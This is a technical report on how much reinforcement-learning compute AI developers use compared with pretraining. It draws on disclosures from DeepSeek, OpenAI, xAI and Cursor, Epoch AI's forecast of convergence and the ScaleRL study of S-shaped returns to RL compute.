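Developers report compute in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) more often than in operations. RL's share is larger when measured in GPU-hours because generating text uses chips inefficiently. In pretraining, the whole text is already available, so a chip can load a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens in parallel. A model writing a rollout must finish each token before starting the next, so the chip spends much of its time fetching weights. Developers can use each fetched weight for more tokens only by generating many rollouts at once, and long rollouts take up memory, which limits how many fit.

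DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip for pretraining, so RL used 3.8% as many. By the counting rule, with the reference model included, RL used at most 2.4% as many operations as pretraining, which assumes that every rollout ran to its maximum length. If rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, the figure would be 0.6%, and RL would have performed about a sixth as many operations per GPU-hour as pretraining.

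The best-known claim of parity has the same problem. A slide from xAI's July 2025 presentation of its Grok 4 model appeared to show equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute, but did not make the unit clear. The comparison was probably in chip time. If so, one commentator estimates that RL used about a fifth as many operations as pretraining, perhaps $6 \times 10^{25}$ against $3 \times 10^{26}$, which would make RL 17% of the combined total rather than 50%.

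That estimate relies on xAI's prices of $3 per million tokens for text the model reads and $15 for text it generates. Reading uses chips much as pretraining does, so the price ratio may indicate how much more chip time generation takes. But generation accounts for only $2N$ of the $8N$ operations per rollout token in RL. If generation is five times slower per operation and the weight updates run as efficiently as pretraining, RL as a whole is only twice as slow, and equal chip time would give an RL share of 33%. For RL as a whole to be five times slower, generation would have to be about 17 times slower, or many chips would have to sit idle. The R1-Zero calculation, which depends on an assumed rollout length, suggests that a fivefold slowdown was possible in early 2025.

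RL's share of the dollar cost can differ from its share of GPU-hours. For R1-Zero the two match, because both stages used the same chip. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, the RL run cost about $200,000 and pretraining $5.3 million. RL also has costs that GPU-hours leave out, such as building environments and paying experts to write tasks. A company that starts from someone else's open model doesn't pay for pretraining, so nearly all of its training budget can go to later stages even when RL accounts for a small part of the operations used to train the model.

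Published figures also usually cover only the final training run. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that AI companies were using a lot of their compute on experiments to find the best training recipes. If a company runs more experiments on RL because the method is newer, its total RL compute will be higher than the figure for the final run.

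### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek's record is the most useful because it has published roughly comparable figures for several models. After pretraining and context-length extension, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) used 5,000 GPU-hours for the rest of its training, or 0.2% of the pretraining total. This slightly understates the compute involved, because part of that later training copied reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, and 5,000 hours is too few to include the RL that produced those models.

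Within weeks, R1-Zero raised RL compute to 3.8% of pretraining compute, or 3.7% of the two combined. To match V3's pretraining in GPU-hours, the same 512 chips would have had to run for about seven months instead of eight days. Lambert's estimate of about 5% for R1 is consistent with this, since R1 went through RL stages that R1-Zero skipped.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reported a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RL, so the figure for RL alone may have been below 10%. DeepSeek's figure for post-training had risen more than fiftyfold in a year. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's narrower world knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to its smaller total training compute, so the additional RL had evidently not made up the difference.

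DeepSeek then increased pretraining compute as well. It trained V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters. By the counting rule, that took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, three times as many as V3, so RL compute would have had to triple to keep the same share.

V4 also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as RL. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several fields, including maths, coding and agent tasks, using fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then trained a single model to match the experts' probabilities on text that the single model had generated, a method called on-policy distillation. This last stage uses about as much compute per token as RL, because the model generates text and learns from it, and at least one expert scores it. But the training signal comes from other models, not directly from a reward. Whether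 this stage is counted as RL could substantially change the RL share.

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it said it had used about ten times as much RL training compute as for its predecessor, o1. It didn't give a baseline, so the increase is little help in comparing RL with pretraining. If pretraining compute stayed the same, a tenfold increase could have taken RL from 1% of that amount to 10%, or from 10% to 100%.

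Cursor has made the highest claims for RL compute relative to pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) said that Cursor had scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1, its first coding agent, and that post-training compute "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". If RL made up nearly all of that post-training, Composer 1's RL used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining, a share similar to R1's. Cursor would then have gone from about R1's level to parity with pretraining in a few months.

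The next model, Composer 2, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote in a March 2026 post that only about a quarter of the finished model's compute came from the base (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026, a marketing company's blog). For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, Cursor says 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". If Cursor measured both models the same way, its own training rose from about three times the base model's compute to nearly six times.

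These shares cover all of Cursor's own training, not just RL. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor continued pretraining the Kimi model on a large amount of data, mostly code, before starting RL. This mid-training counts as pretraining. For RL to exceed all the pretraining, including Moonshot's, it would have had to make up at least two-thirds of Cursor's own training in Composer 2 and about 59% in Composer 2.5. Both are plausible, but Cursor's announcements don't give the split.

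Two unusual features of the Composer models also favour a high RL share. They specialise in coding, which suits RL, and Cursor didn't pay for the original pretraining. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times as much total compute. Because that model needs its own pretraining, its RL share could be lower than Composer 2.5's even if Cursor spends far more on RL.

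Task supply became a concern as RL budgets grew. Cursor says that Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the company selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

| Date | Model | Disclosure | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training was 0.2% of pretraining | H800 GPU-hours | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
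| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL was 3.8% of V3's pretraining | H800 GPU-hours | *DeepSeek-R1* and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | About ten times o1's RL compute, with no baseline | Unspecified compute | OpenAI's release announcement |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | RL apparently equal to pretraining | Unclear, probably chip time | xAI's launch presentation |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training was over 10% of pretraining | Cost | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
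| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Post-training exceeded the base model's pretraining | Unspecified compute | Cursor |
| Mar 2026 | Composer 2 | About 75% of the total came after the base model, including continued pretraining | Unspecified compute | Robinson, quoted by Digital Applied |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | 85% of the total came after the base model, in "additional training and RL" | Unspecified compute | Cursor |

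RL budgets are clearly growing relative to pretraining budgets, as the experience view predicts. But the table is a poor basis for a growth curve, because the entries at the bottom come from a different kind of developer than those at the top and measure different things. DeepSeek's own figures are the safest guide to the trend, and they put RL budgets well below pretraining budgets.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, has seen a similar shift. Chetan Rane of Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). These figures measure one supplier's workload, not compute. Developers collect most pretraining text without a supplier like Scale AI, so RL would grow faster in such a company's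 work than in training as a whole.

### Epoch AI's forecast of convergence

In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that growth in RL compute would soon slow to match growth in total training compute. While RL is a small part of training, a developer can increase it tenfold without needing many more chips. Once RL is half of training, even eliminating pretraining would free only enough compute to double it. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the total budget.

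Suppose RL starts at 4% of the total training budget and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. RL's share would rise to 10% after one year, 25% after two and 62.5% after three. It would exceed 100% during the fourth year, so RL's growth must slow before then. If RL instead grew tenfold every six months, its share would reach 100% by the end of the first year. Transformer quotes Epoch researchers as saying that post-training's growth rates probably couldn't be sustained "for much more than a year".

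Convergence here means that RL compute stops growing faster than total compute, which could happen when RL's share is 30% or 80%. The forecast is only that the period of very fast growth would be short. This is a weaker claim than the bottleneck view because it doesn't require RL to stop being useful.

A pause in pretraining growth made RL's share of training compute rise faster in 2025 than RL spending alone would have. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Scaling up pretraining at the pace of earlier GPT models would have required about $10^{27}$ operations, which Josh You thought would take at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of the year, but the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Reasoning training offered similar gains for far less compute,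 so it made sense to postpone a larger pretraining run.

Even then, many people expected pretraining to grow again. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that this would happen once returns from reasoning slowed to the same rate as returns from pretraining. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, though Josh You did not expect a training run of $10^{27}$ operations before 2027. By late 2025, according to the publication Transformer, the cost of effective post-training had grown to be comparable with that of pretraining.

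Developments since then roughly fit the forecast, as pretraining grew again after RL expanded at both DeepSeek and Cursor. DeepSeek increased its post-training budget in 2025 and then tripled pretraining for V4. Cursor passed parity by its own measure and then began training a larger model from scratch. But testing the forecast properly would require RL compute figures for successive models from the same frontier developer, which the disclosures in the table don't provide. DeepSeek's ratio rose from 3.8% for R1-Zero to over 10% for V3.2 eleven months later, which may have been slower growth than Epoch expected.

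### What OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest

OpenAI provided indirect evidence in November 2026 with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which is their average loss per token on text they did not train on. A lower number means better prediction. Pachocki argues that developers should use this measure to agree on limits to AI development, but the values also show when pretraining improved.

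GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, a model scoring 0.99 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (as a geometric mean). That probability rises to 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's plot shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then steep gains in 2026. OpenAI's models became far more capable between those two releases. If the plot is accurate, most of that progress came from RL, other post-training and longer reasoning at inference time rather than from better base models. This is consistent with RL growing faster than pretraining during that time. The 2026 gains suggest that OpenAI then began investing heavily in pretraining again.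 OpenAI attributes these gains mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI systems automating research.

However, perplexity can't be converted into a compute budget. Better algorithms or data can lower it without more compute. A developer can also use more compute and get the same perplexity, for instance by training a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run. The flat period therefore doesn't show that pretraining compute stayed level, and the later drop doesn't show how much it rose. The post gives no compute figures for either stage.

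The flat period may also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics have asked whether the plot accounts for the change. If each new token covers 10% more text on average, a model with the same loss per token has a 9% lower loss per character, a reduction as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Toby Ord has also questioned whether the curve's shape reflects the measurement more than real progress.

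Another limitation is the test text, which is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Improvement on code may not match improvement on history or medicine, and a developer could lower the score by adding more code to its pretraining data without making the model better overall. OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of text can mislead, especially for older models trained on little code.

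OpenAI also points out that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, since some text is impossible to predict. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.6, but about a quarter if it were 0.3.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different developers' scores weren't directly comparable. Microsoft did report a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These two scores are comparable only because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI gave it access to the test set.

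Some evidence suggests that a base model's loss affects what RL can achieve. Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of additional pretraining on code, then ran the same RL training on each version. Versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. The experiment compared only three levels of pretraining and covered only coding, and its test for loss was closely related to the RL tasks.

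OpenAI's post goes much further, describing pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways to draw out abilities the base model already has. This is close to the selection view, and it comes from a company that has invested heavily in RL. The post's main evidence is that new abilities appeared as perplexity fell. But OpenAI could also have changed its RL between models, so the correlation doesn't show which stage produced the results in mathematics. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increased what models can do without reducing their perplexity.

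### What remains undisclosed

None of the disclosures in the table gives an RL share in operations. R1-Zero comes closest, because DeepSeek published its hardware, number of steps, batch size and length limits, which are enough to calculate an upper bound. DeepSeek did not disclose how much of V3.2's post-training budget went to RL. For the Composer models, Cursor did not disclose the split between RL and continued pretraining, or the unit in which it measured compute. OpenAI did not give the baseline for o3, and xAI did not clearly state what its Grok 4 slide compared.

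Even a complete set of these figures would depend on how developers separate pretraining from RL. OpenAI notes that algorithmic progress can make the two harder to distinguish. A company might use RL to produce millions of good solutions and then include them in the next model's pretraining data. It would count those tokens as pretraining, even though they had been selected by a reward.

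## What the ScaleRL study found about returns to RL compute

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance changes with RL compute. The team, from Meta and several universities, presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They found that performance in a stable RL run follows an S-shaped curve that levels off, and that they could usually predict the second half of a run from the first. They also put together a training recipe, ScaleRL, whose performance levels off higher than that of the older recipes they tested.

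### The curve

Let $R_C$ be the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of RL, meaning the average share of attempts that succeed. The curve is

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before RL. $A$ is the asymptote, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Khatri and colleagues treat $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ as measures of efficiency because they affect how soon a run gets near its asymptote but not its height.

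Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.30, with $A = 0.61$, $B = 2$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 3{,}000$ GPU-hours. After 3,000 hours it reaches 0.455, halfway from 0.30 to 0.61. Quadrupling the compute to 12,000 hours adds 13.7 percentage points, bringing the pass rate to 0.592. Quadrupling it again to 48,000 hours adds only 1.7 points, for a pass rate of 0.609.

Well past the midpoint, the remaining gap $A - R_C$ is approximately $(A - R_0)(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$, so each doubling of compute removes about three-quarters of the gap when $B = 2$ and about half when $B = 1$.

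Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, which here would be $R_C = A - D/C^B$ for some constant $D$. The S-curve approaches this form at high compute, so a power law describes only the upper part of the curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their longest run, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, they got an asymptote of 1.0, although the run levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 for both ranges.

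### How the experiments worked

Most experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. The team first fine-tuned it on 32 billion tokens of reasoning examples, so $R_0$ is the pass rate of a fine-tuned model rather than a base model. They then ran RL on Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 maths problems whose answers a program can check. They held back 1,000 of these and tested the model on them every 100 RL steps, with 16 attempts per problem.

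A standard run used 80 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, of which 64 generated rollouts and 16 updated the weights. Each step used 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 problems. A rollout could contain up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of solution. One pass through the problems, or epoch, took about 1,000 steps and 1,500 GPU-hours. The pass rate rose very quickly during the first epoch, so the team usually left that epoch out when fitting the curve.

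The researchers first changed one design choice at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and ran leave-one-out experiments, each of which returned one choice to its baseline setting and kept the others. These runs used 16,000 GPU-hours each. The researchers fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each run and checked its forecast against the rest. Finally, they tried ScaleRL with bigger batches, longer outputs, a larger model and a mixture of maths and code.

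To see how much the fits vary by chance, the team trained ScaleRL three times with the same settings. The asymptotes varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the team adopted 0.02 as the margin of error. Three runs are a small sample for estimating that margin, and all three used the stable final recipe. Fits to less stable recipes could vary more.

### What the recipe contains

Every part of ScaleRL came from earlier work. It reduces idle time with PipelineRL, which, much like Cursor's system, runs generation and training at the same time and sends new weights to the generating chips even partway through a rollout. The trainer waits if it gets more than eight steps ahead, so that rollouts never come from a badly outdated policy.

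ScaleRL also replaces the GRPO objective with one called CISPO, from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Where GRPO's clip would drop a token from the update, CISPO caps the token's weight and keeps it in. Each token $y_t$ contributes

$$\min(\rho_t,\, \varepsilon_{\max})\; A_i \,\log \pi_\theta(y_t),$$

where $\rho_t$ is GRPO's probability ratio for that token and $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage. The algorithm treats the capped ratio as a fixed number when it works out how to change the weights.

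The next change in ScaleRL is to compute the logits with 32-bit numbers, both in the software that generates text and in the software that trains the model. Logits are the scores that become token probabilities. The two programs can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, which makes $\rho_t$ differ from 1 even before any update. The problem is worst in the model's final layer, which produces the logits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding can change a logit of 20 by as much as 0.06, enough to shift $\rho_t$ by about 6%.

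ScaleRL leaves a problem out of the update when all its rollouts get the same reward, and permanently drops any problem that the policy has solved in at least 90% of its attempts. To keep rollouts from growing too long, it interrupts the reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens with a message that time is up. It gives each problem equal weight in the update and divides advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch instead of within each problem's group of rollouts.

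Overlong outputs were a useful warning sign of instability. At a batch size of 768, runs usually became unstable once 10–15% of rollouts hit the length limit, and their performance did not recover without intervention. ScaleRL kept this proportion below 5% for more than 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model.

### How good the forecasts were

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours over 7,400 steps, with a batch size of 2,048 instead of the standard 768. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours had an asymptote of 0.645 and closely matched the results from the second 50,000. The paper's often-quoted figure of 0.61 is the asymptote for the standard batch size. The team also ran Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 17 billion active parameters, for 50,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours of that run predicted performance up to 45,000.

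These tests were easier than they look from the number of hours. According to the fitted curve, the 100,000-hour run had made 93% of its maximum gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. If it started at a pass rate of 0.30, the forecast covered a rise of about 1.6 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error for $A$.

But the forecasts could still have failed. The same curve rises from 80% to 93% of the total gain between 25,000 and 50,000 hours. Another increase of that size with the next doubling would have taken performance past 100% of the predicted gain by 100,000 hours. Instead, the run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. It also continued for those 50,000 extra hours without collapsing, which many earlier RL recipes could not have done. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a stable run whose gains have started to slow will keep slowing, but it provides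 much less evidence about forecasts made earlier in a run.

### Which choices raise the asymptote

In the first round of experiments, several choices seemed to raise the asymptote a lot. Computing logits with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. CISPO and GSPO both did much better than the DAPO objective. GSPO, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team, computes one probability ratio for a whole rollout. Averaging by problem, leaving out uniform groups and dropping mastered problems also gave higher asymptotes. The three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well.

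Most of these differences disappeared in the leave-one-out experiments. The asymptote stayed within 0.02 of ScaleRL's whichever single choice the team reversed, but efficiency changed. To compare efficiency fairly, the team refitted the curves with a common asymptote, which gave $B = 2.01$ for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with the DAPO objective. Even the switch to 32-bit logits barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's asymptote once the rest of the recipe was in place, though it did help Scout.

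This makes it hard to say which choices affect the asymptote $A$ and which affect efficiency, $B$, and the study's summaries are inconsistent. In the abstract, Khatri and colleagues list the method for handling outdated rollouts among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but in an appendix they write that it also affects the asymptote. In their conference slides, they credit the objective and the 32-bit logits with raising the asymptote, and put PipelineRL and the choice of problems under efficiency. Yet in the first round, dropping mastered problems raised the asymptote.

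The most likely explanation is that several of these choices fix the same weakness. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so almost any change that stabilized it let the score rise further. Once other parts of the recipe had made training stable, each fix made less difference. If so, a low asymptote in the first round reflected how soon a recipe became unstable, while the shared value near 0.61 was closer to a limit set by the model, the problems and the remaining settings. The first-round asymptotes were also less certain, because the fit leaves out the early hours and a 4,000-hour run then provides only about 17 test results for a curve with three unknowns.

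DAPO, one of the less stable methods, was sensitive to its upper clipping limit. Raising the limit from 0.26 to 0.27 lowered the asymptote from 0.530 to 0.480, according to a review of the study on a practitioner's blog, also titled *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The review calls tuning this setting a bottleneck in itself. CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO was also insensitive to small changes in its settings, but its runs sometimes collapsed partway through. The team could recover the smaller model's runs by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but runs on Scout kept collapsing.

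Developers are better off comparing recipes by their fitted curves than by their early results, because one recipe can lead another for the first few thousand hours and still level off below it. Khatri and colleagues warn in the slides that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

### Batch size, output length and model size

Larger changes to the scale of training did move the finished recipe's asymptote. The table gives the values that Khatri and colleagues fitted. The standard version uses batches of 768 rollouts, 16 rollouts per problem and outputs of up to about 14,000 tokens.

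| Version of ScaleRL | $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Outputs of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 8 rollouts per problem | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 24 rollouts per problem | 0.590 | 2.22 | 3,054 |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |
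| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Maths and code together, maths results | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Maths and code together, code results | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

Bigger batches and longer outputs each raised the asymptote by 0.035, more than the margin of error. Both also more than quadrupled the GPU-hours the run needed to make half of its gain. A developer who compared versions with and without these changes after 3,000 GPU-hours would therefore have chosen the one with the lower asymptote.

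Changing the number of rollouts per problem at a fixed total batch size had little effect. Khatri and colleagues call this a second-order choice at moderate batch sizes and say clearer differences might appear with much larger batches. Adding code problems also changed the asymptote for maths by no more than the margin of error.

Using a larger model made the biggest difference. Scout's asymptote was 0.10 higher than the standard 8-billion-parameter run's, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This matches the selection view's prediction that a better starting model raises the ceiling. But the comparison covers only two models, which differ in more than size, and the study did not vary how much pretraining a given model had received.

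The results for batch size and output length are harder to explain under a strict version of the selection view. The starting model was the same in each case, but the fitted asymptote changed with how the team ran RL, so it is not a fixed property of the base model. Longer outputs may give the model more room to use abilities it already had. That explanation fits the batch size result less easily, because the length limit for each attempt stayed the same.

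### What the asymptote applies to

Khatri and colleagues state that their equation applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. In their setup, adding RL compute meant training on the same problems again. The 100,000-hour run made the equivalent of about 18 passes through the training set, if its batch size of 2,048 counts rollouts. (The paper uses the word "prompts" in one place, but its other batch sizes count rollouts.) Problems that were hard for the policy would have appeared more often than that, because the recipe dropped the ones the policy had mastered.

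A curve may level off under these conditions because the model has learned what it could from this set of problems, because the remaining problems are so hard that it almost never produces a correct solution to learn from, or because some attempts fail when they reach the length limit. The study does not separate these causes, so a plateau does not show that RL itself has reached its limit. The study also does not test the experience view's main prediction, that a steady supply of harder tasks, like those Cursor added during its Composer 2.5 run, would keep raising the asymptote.

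The run was also small compared with a modern pretraining run, although it used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. On the same reading of the batch size, it generated about 15 million rollouts and at most 0.22 trillion tokens. If the 8-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 was, then by the counting rule the RL run used at most about 2% as many operations as pretraining. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about returns when RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

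The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. This follows standard practice in pretraining research, where testing on similar text gives the smoothest curves, but it leaves open whether the gains carry over to other tasks. The team checked some of these, including the AIME 2024 maths competition and a coding benchmark, and saw broadly similar trends. With smaller batches, however, performance on other benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising, so the problem would not have been visible in the fitted curve. Larger batches avoided the stagnation in the team's experiments.

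In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Lambert calls the ScaleRL paper a must-read but considers its curves less fundamental than the scaling laws for pretraining. He thinks they are most useful for choosing which algorithm to run for longer on a given base model. He notes that the paper offers no guidance on choosing the base model and does not test how different data affects the results. In his team's experience, an 8-billion-parameter model can solve most problems like those in Polaris after simple fine-tuning on reasoning examples, so he wants to see the trends reproduced with harder data.

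Another limit is that no one can reliably estimate an asymptote before the curve has started to bend. Take the earlier example, with $R_0 = 0.30$, $A = 0.61$, $B = 2$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 3{,}000$, and compare it with a second curve that has the same $R_0$ but $A = 0.90$, $B = 1.6$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 5{,}800$. Between 1,500 and 3,000 GPU-hours, the two never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. Noise in the test results could easily hide that gap, so a developer who stopped at 3,000 hours would have almost no way to tell which curve the run was on. By 12,000 hours the first curve has reached 0.59 and the second 0.76, and by 48,000 hours they have reached 0.61 and 0.88.

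### Later tests of the curve

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran into this problem when they tested the curve on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. They trained one copy on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both the S-curve and a log-linear curve to the first 200 RL steps of each run. A log-linear curve rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The team then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

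The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, with no clear sign of levelling off. The run trained on maths and code began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better. Forecasts for maths benchmarks were reliable for both runs, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. These results add to the earlier evidence because Khatri and colleagues had based their forecasts only on problems like those used in training.

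The fitted asymptotes in the Qwen experiments were often of little use. For the maths-only run, the fit for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench gave an asymptote of 1.0, the highest value allowed, with a midpoint far beyond the measured range. For the mixed run on the same benchmark, the asymptote was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn that these numbers do not establish long-run ceilings. Their fits covered only about two passes through the maths problems, whereas Khatri and colleagues usually discarded the first pass and continued for many more. The results therefore don't contradict ScaleRL's longer fits, but they show that a short run provides little information about its asymptote.

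The same paper offers a reason why both curves fit so well. In a simplified mathematical model, RL shifts probability among a fixed set of solution strategies, and the team proves that both curves approximate the resulting gains over a limited range of compute. Neither proof applies far outside that range. The paper also notes that Meta reported log-linear gains from RL on its 2026 model Muse Spark. Accuracy can't rise that way forever, since it can't exceed 100%, but the middle of an S-curve looks log-linear.

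Other studies have also had difficulty estimating ceilings from runs that had not levelled off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which studies models that play chess, estimates ceilings only for its smallest models, which have 20 million parameters, because no others came close enough to levelling off. Larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much RL compute per run, and the study uses a log-linear approximation elsewhere. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fits a different levelling-off curve to models trained on progressively harder tasks. It finds a reliable lower bound for every ceiling but a poor upper bound for the two runs furthest from levelling off, because data from a run that is still improving can rule out low ceilings much more easily than high ones.

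The S-curve has nevertheless become a common tool. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses it for a system that generates its own practice problems for proving theorems. The paper reports that the fitted asymptote varied by only 1.1% when the researchers removed up to 30% of the final data or a random half of all the data. They still use the fits to supplement long runs, not replace them, because nobody can observe a true asymptote. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that the curve describes most of its RL runs but not the unstable ones. For those, the paper uses the best performance reached before the run ended or collapsed.

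There is less agreement about the best mathematical form. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues use a power law to describe RL on maths across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, since a power law has the same form as the upper part of an S-curve. The choice matters mainly for predicting performance far beyond the data, where the forecasts can differ widely.

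The most direct challenge to a specific ScaleRL result concerns the number of rollouts per problem. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how developers should divide a given number of rollouts. They tried groups of 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem on three base models. Runs with small groups improved quickly but levelled off at a lower reward, so the best group size rose with the compute budget. In one set of experiments, it stopped rising at 512. Khatri and colleagues had tested only groups of 8 to 32 and kept the total batch fixed, so both results can be right. But the newer result shows that group size can affect where a run levels off, so it is more than a minor choice for a developer with a large budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also argue that some levelling off is to be expected whenever the base model and the set of problems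 stay fixed.

### Reward without a measure of distance

ScaleRL has no KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues left it out of their baseline from the start, in line with recent reports on large RL runs. *IsoCompute Playbook* suggests that this choice suits hard problems better than easy ones. In its experiments, a KL penalty combined with a bonus for high entropy gave the best reward on problems the model could already solve fairly often. On hard problems, the same combination made training unstable, so the team removed both. ProRL, an earlier study of long RL runs, kept a KL penalty.

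The S-curve predicts how much reward a policy will earn but doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. Two runs could have the same $A$, $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ while one stayed close to its starting model and the other developed a very different way of reasoning. The policy can also keep changing after the curve flattens. As long as some groups contain both successes and failures, RL keeps producing updates, which can alter how the model writes and reasons even if its pass rate stays the same.

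Khatri and colleagues tracked entropy, which fell during training in all their experiments as the policies became less varied. But entropy was a poor guide to performance. Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at each step, but the larger-batch run did much better on other benchmarks. Entropy is also no substitute for KL divergence, because a policy can become less varied by concentrating either on outputs the original model already preferred or on outputs it rarely produced.

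## Whether further RL compute is worth its cost

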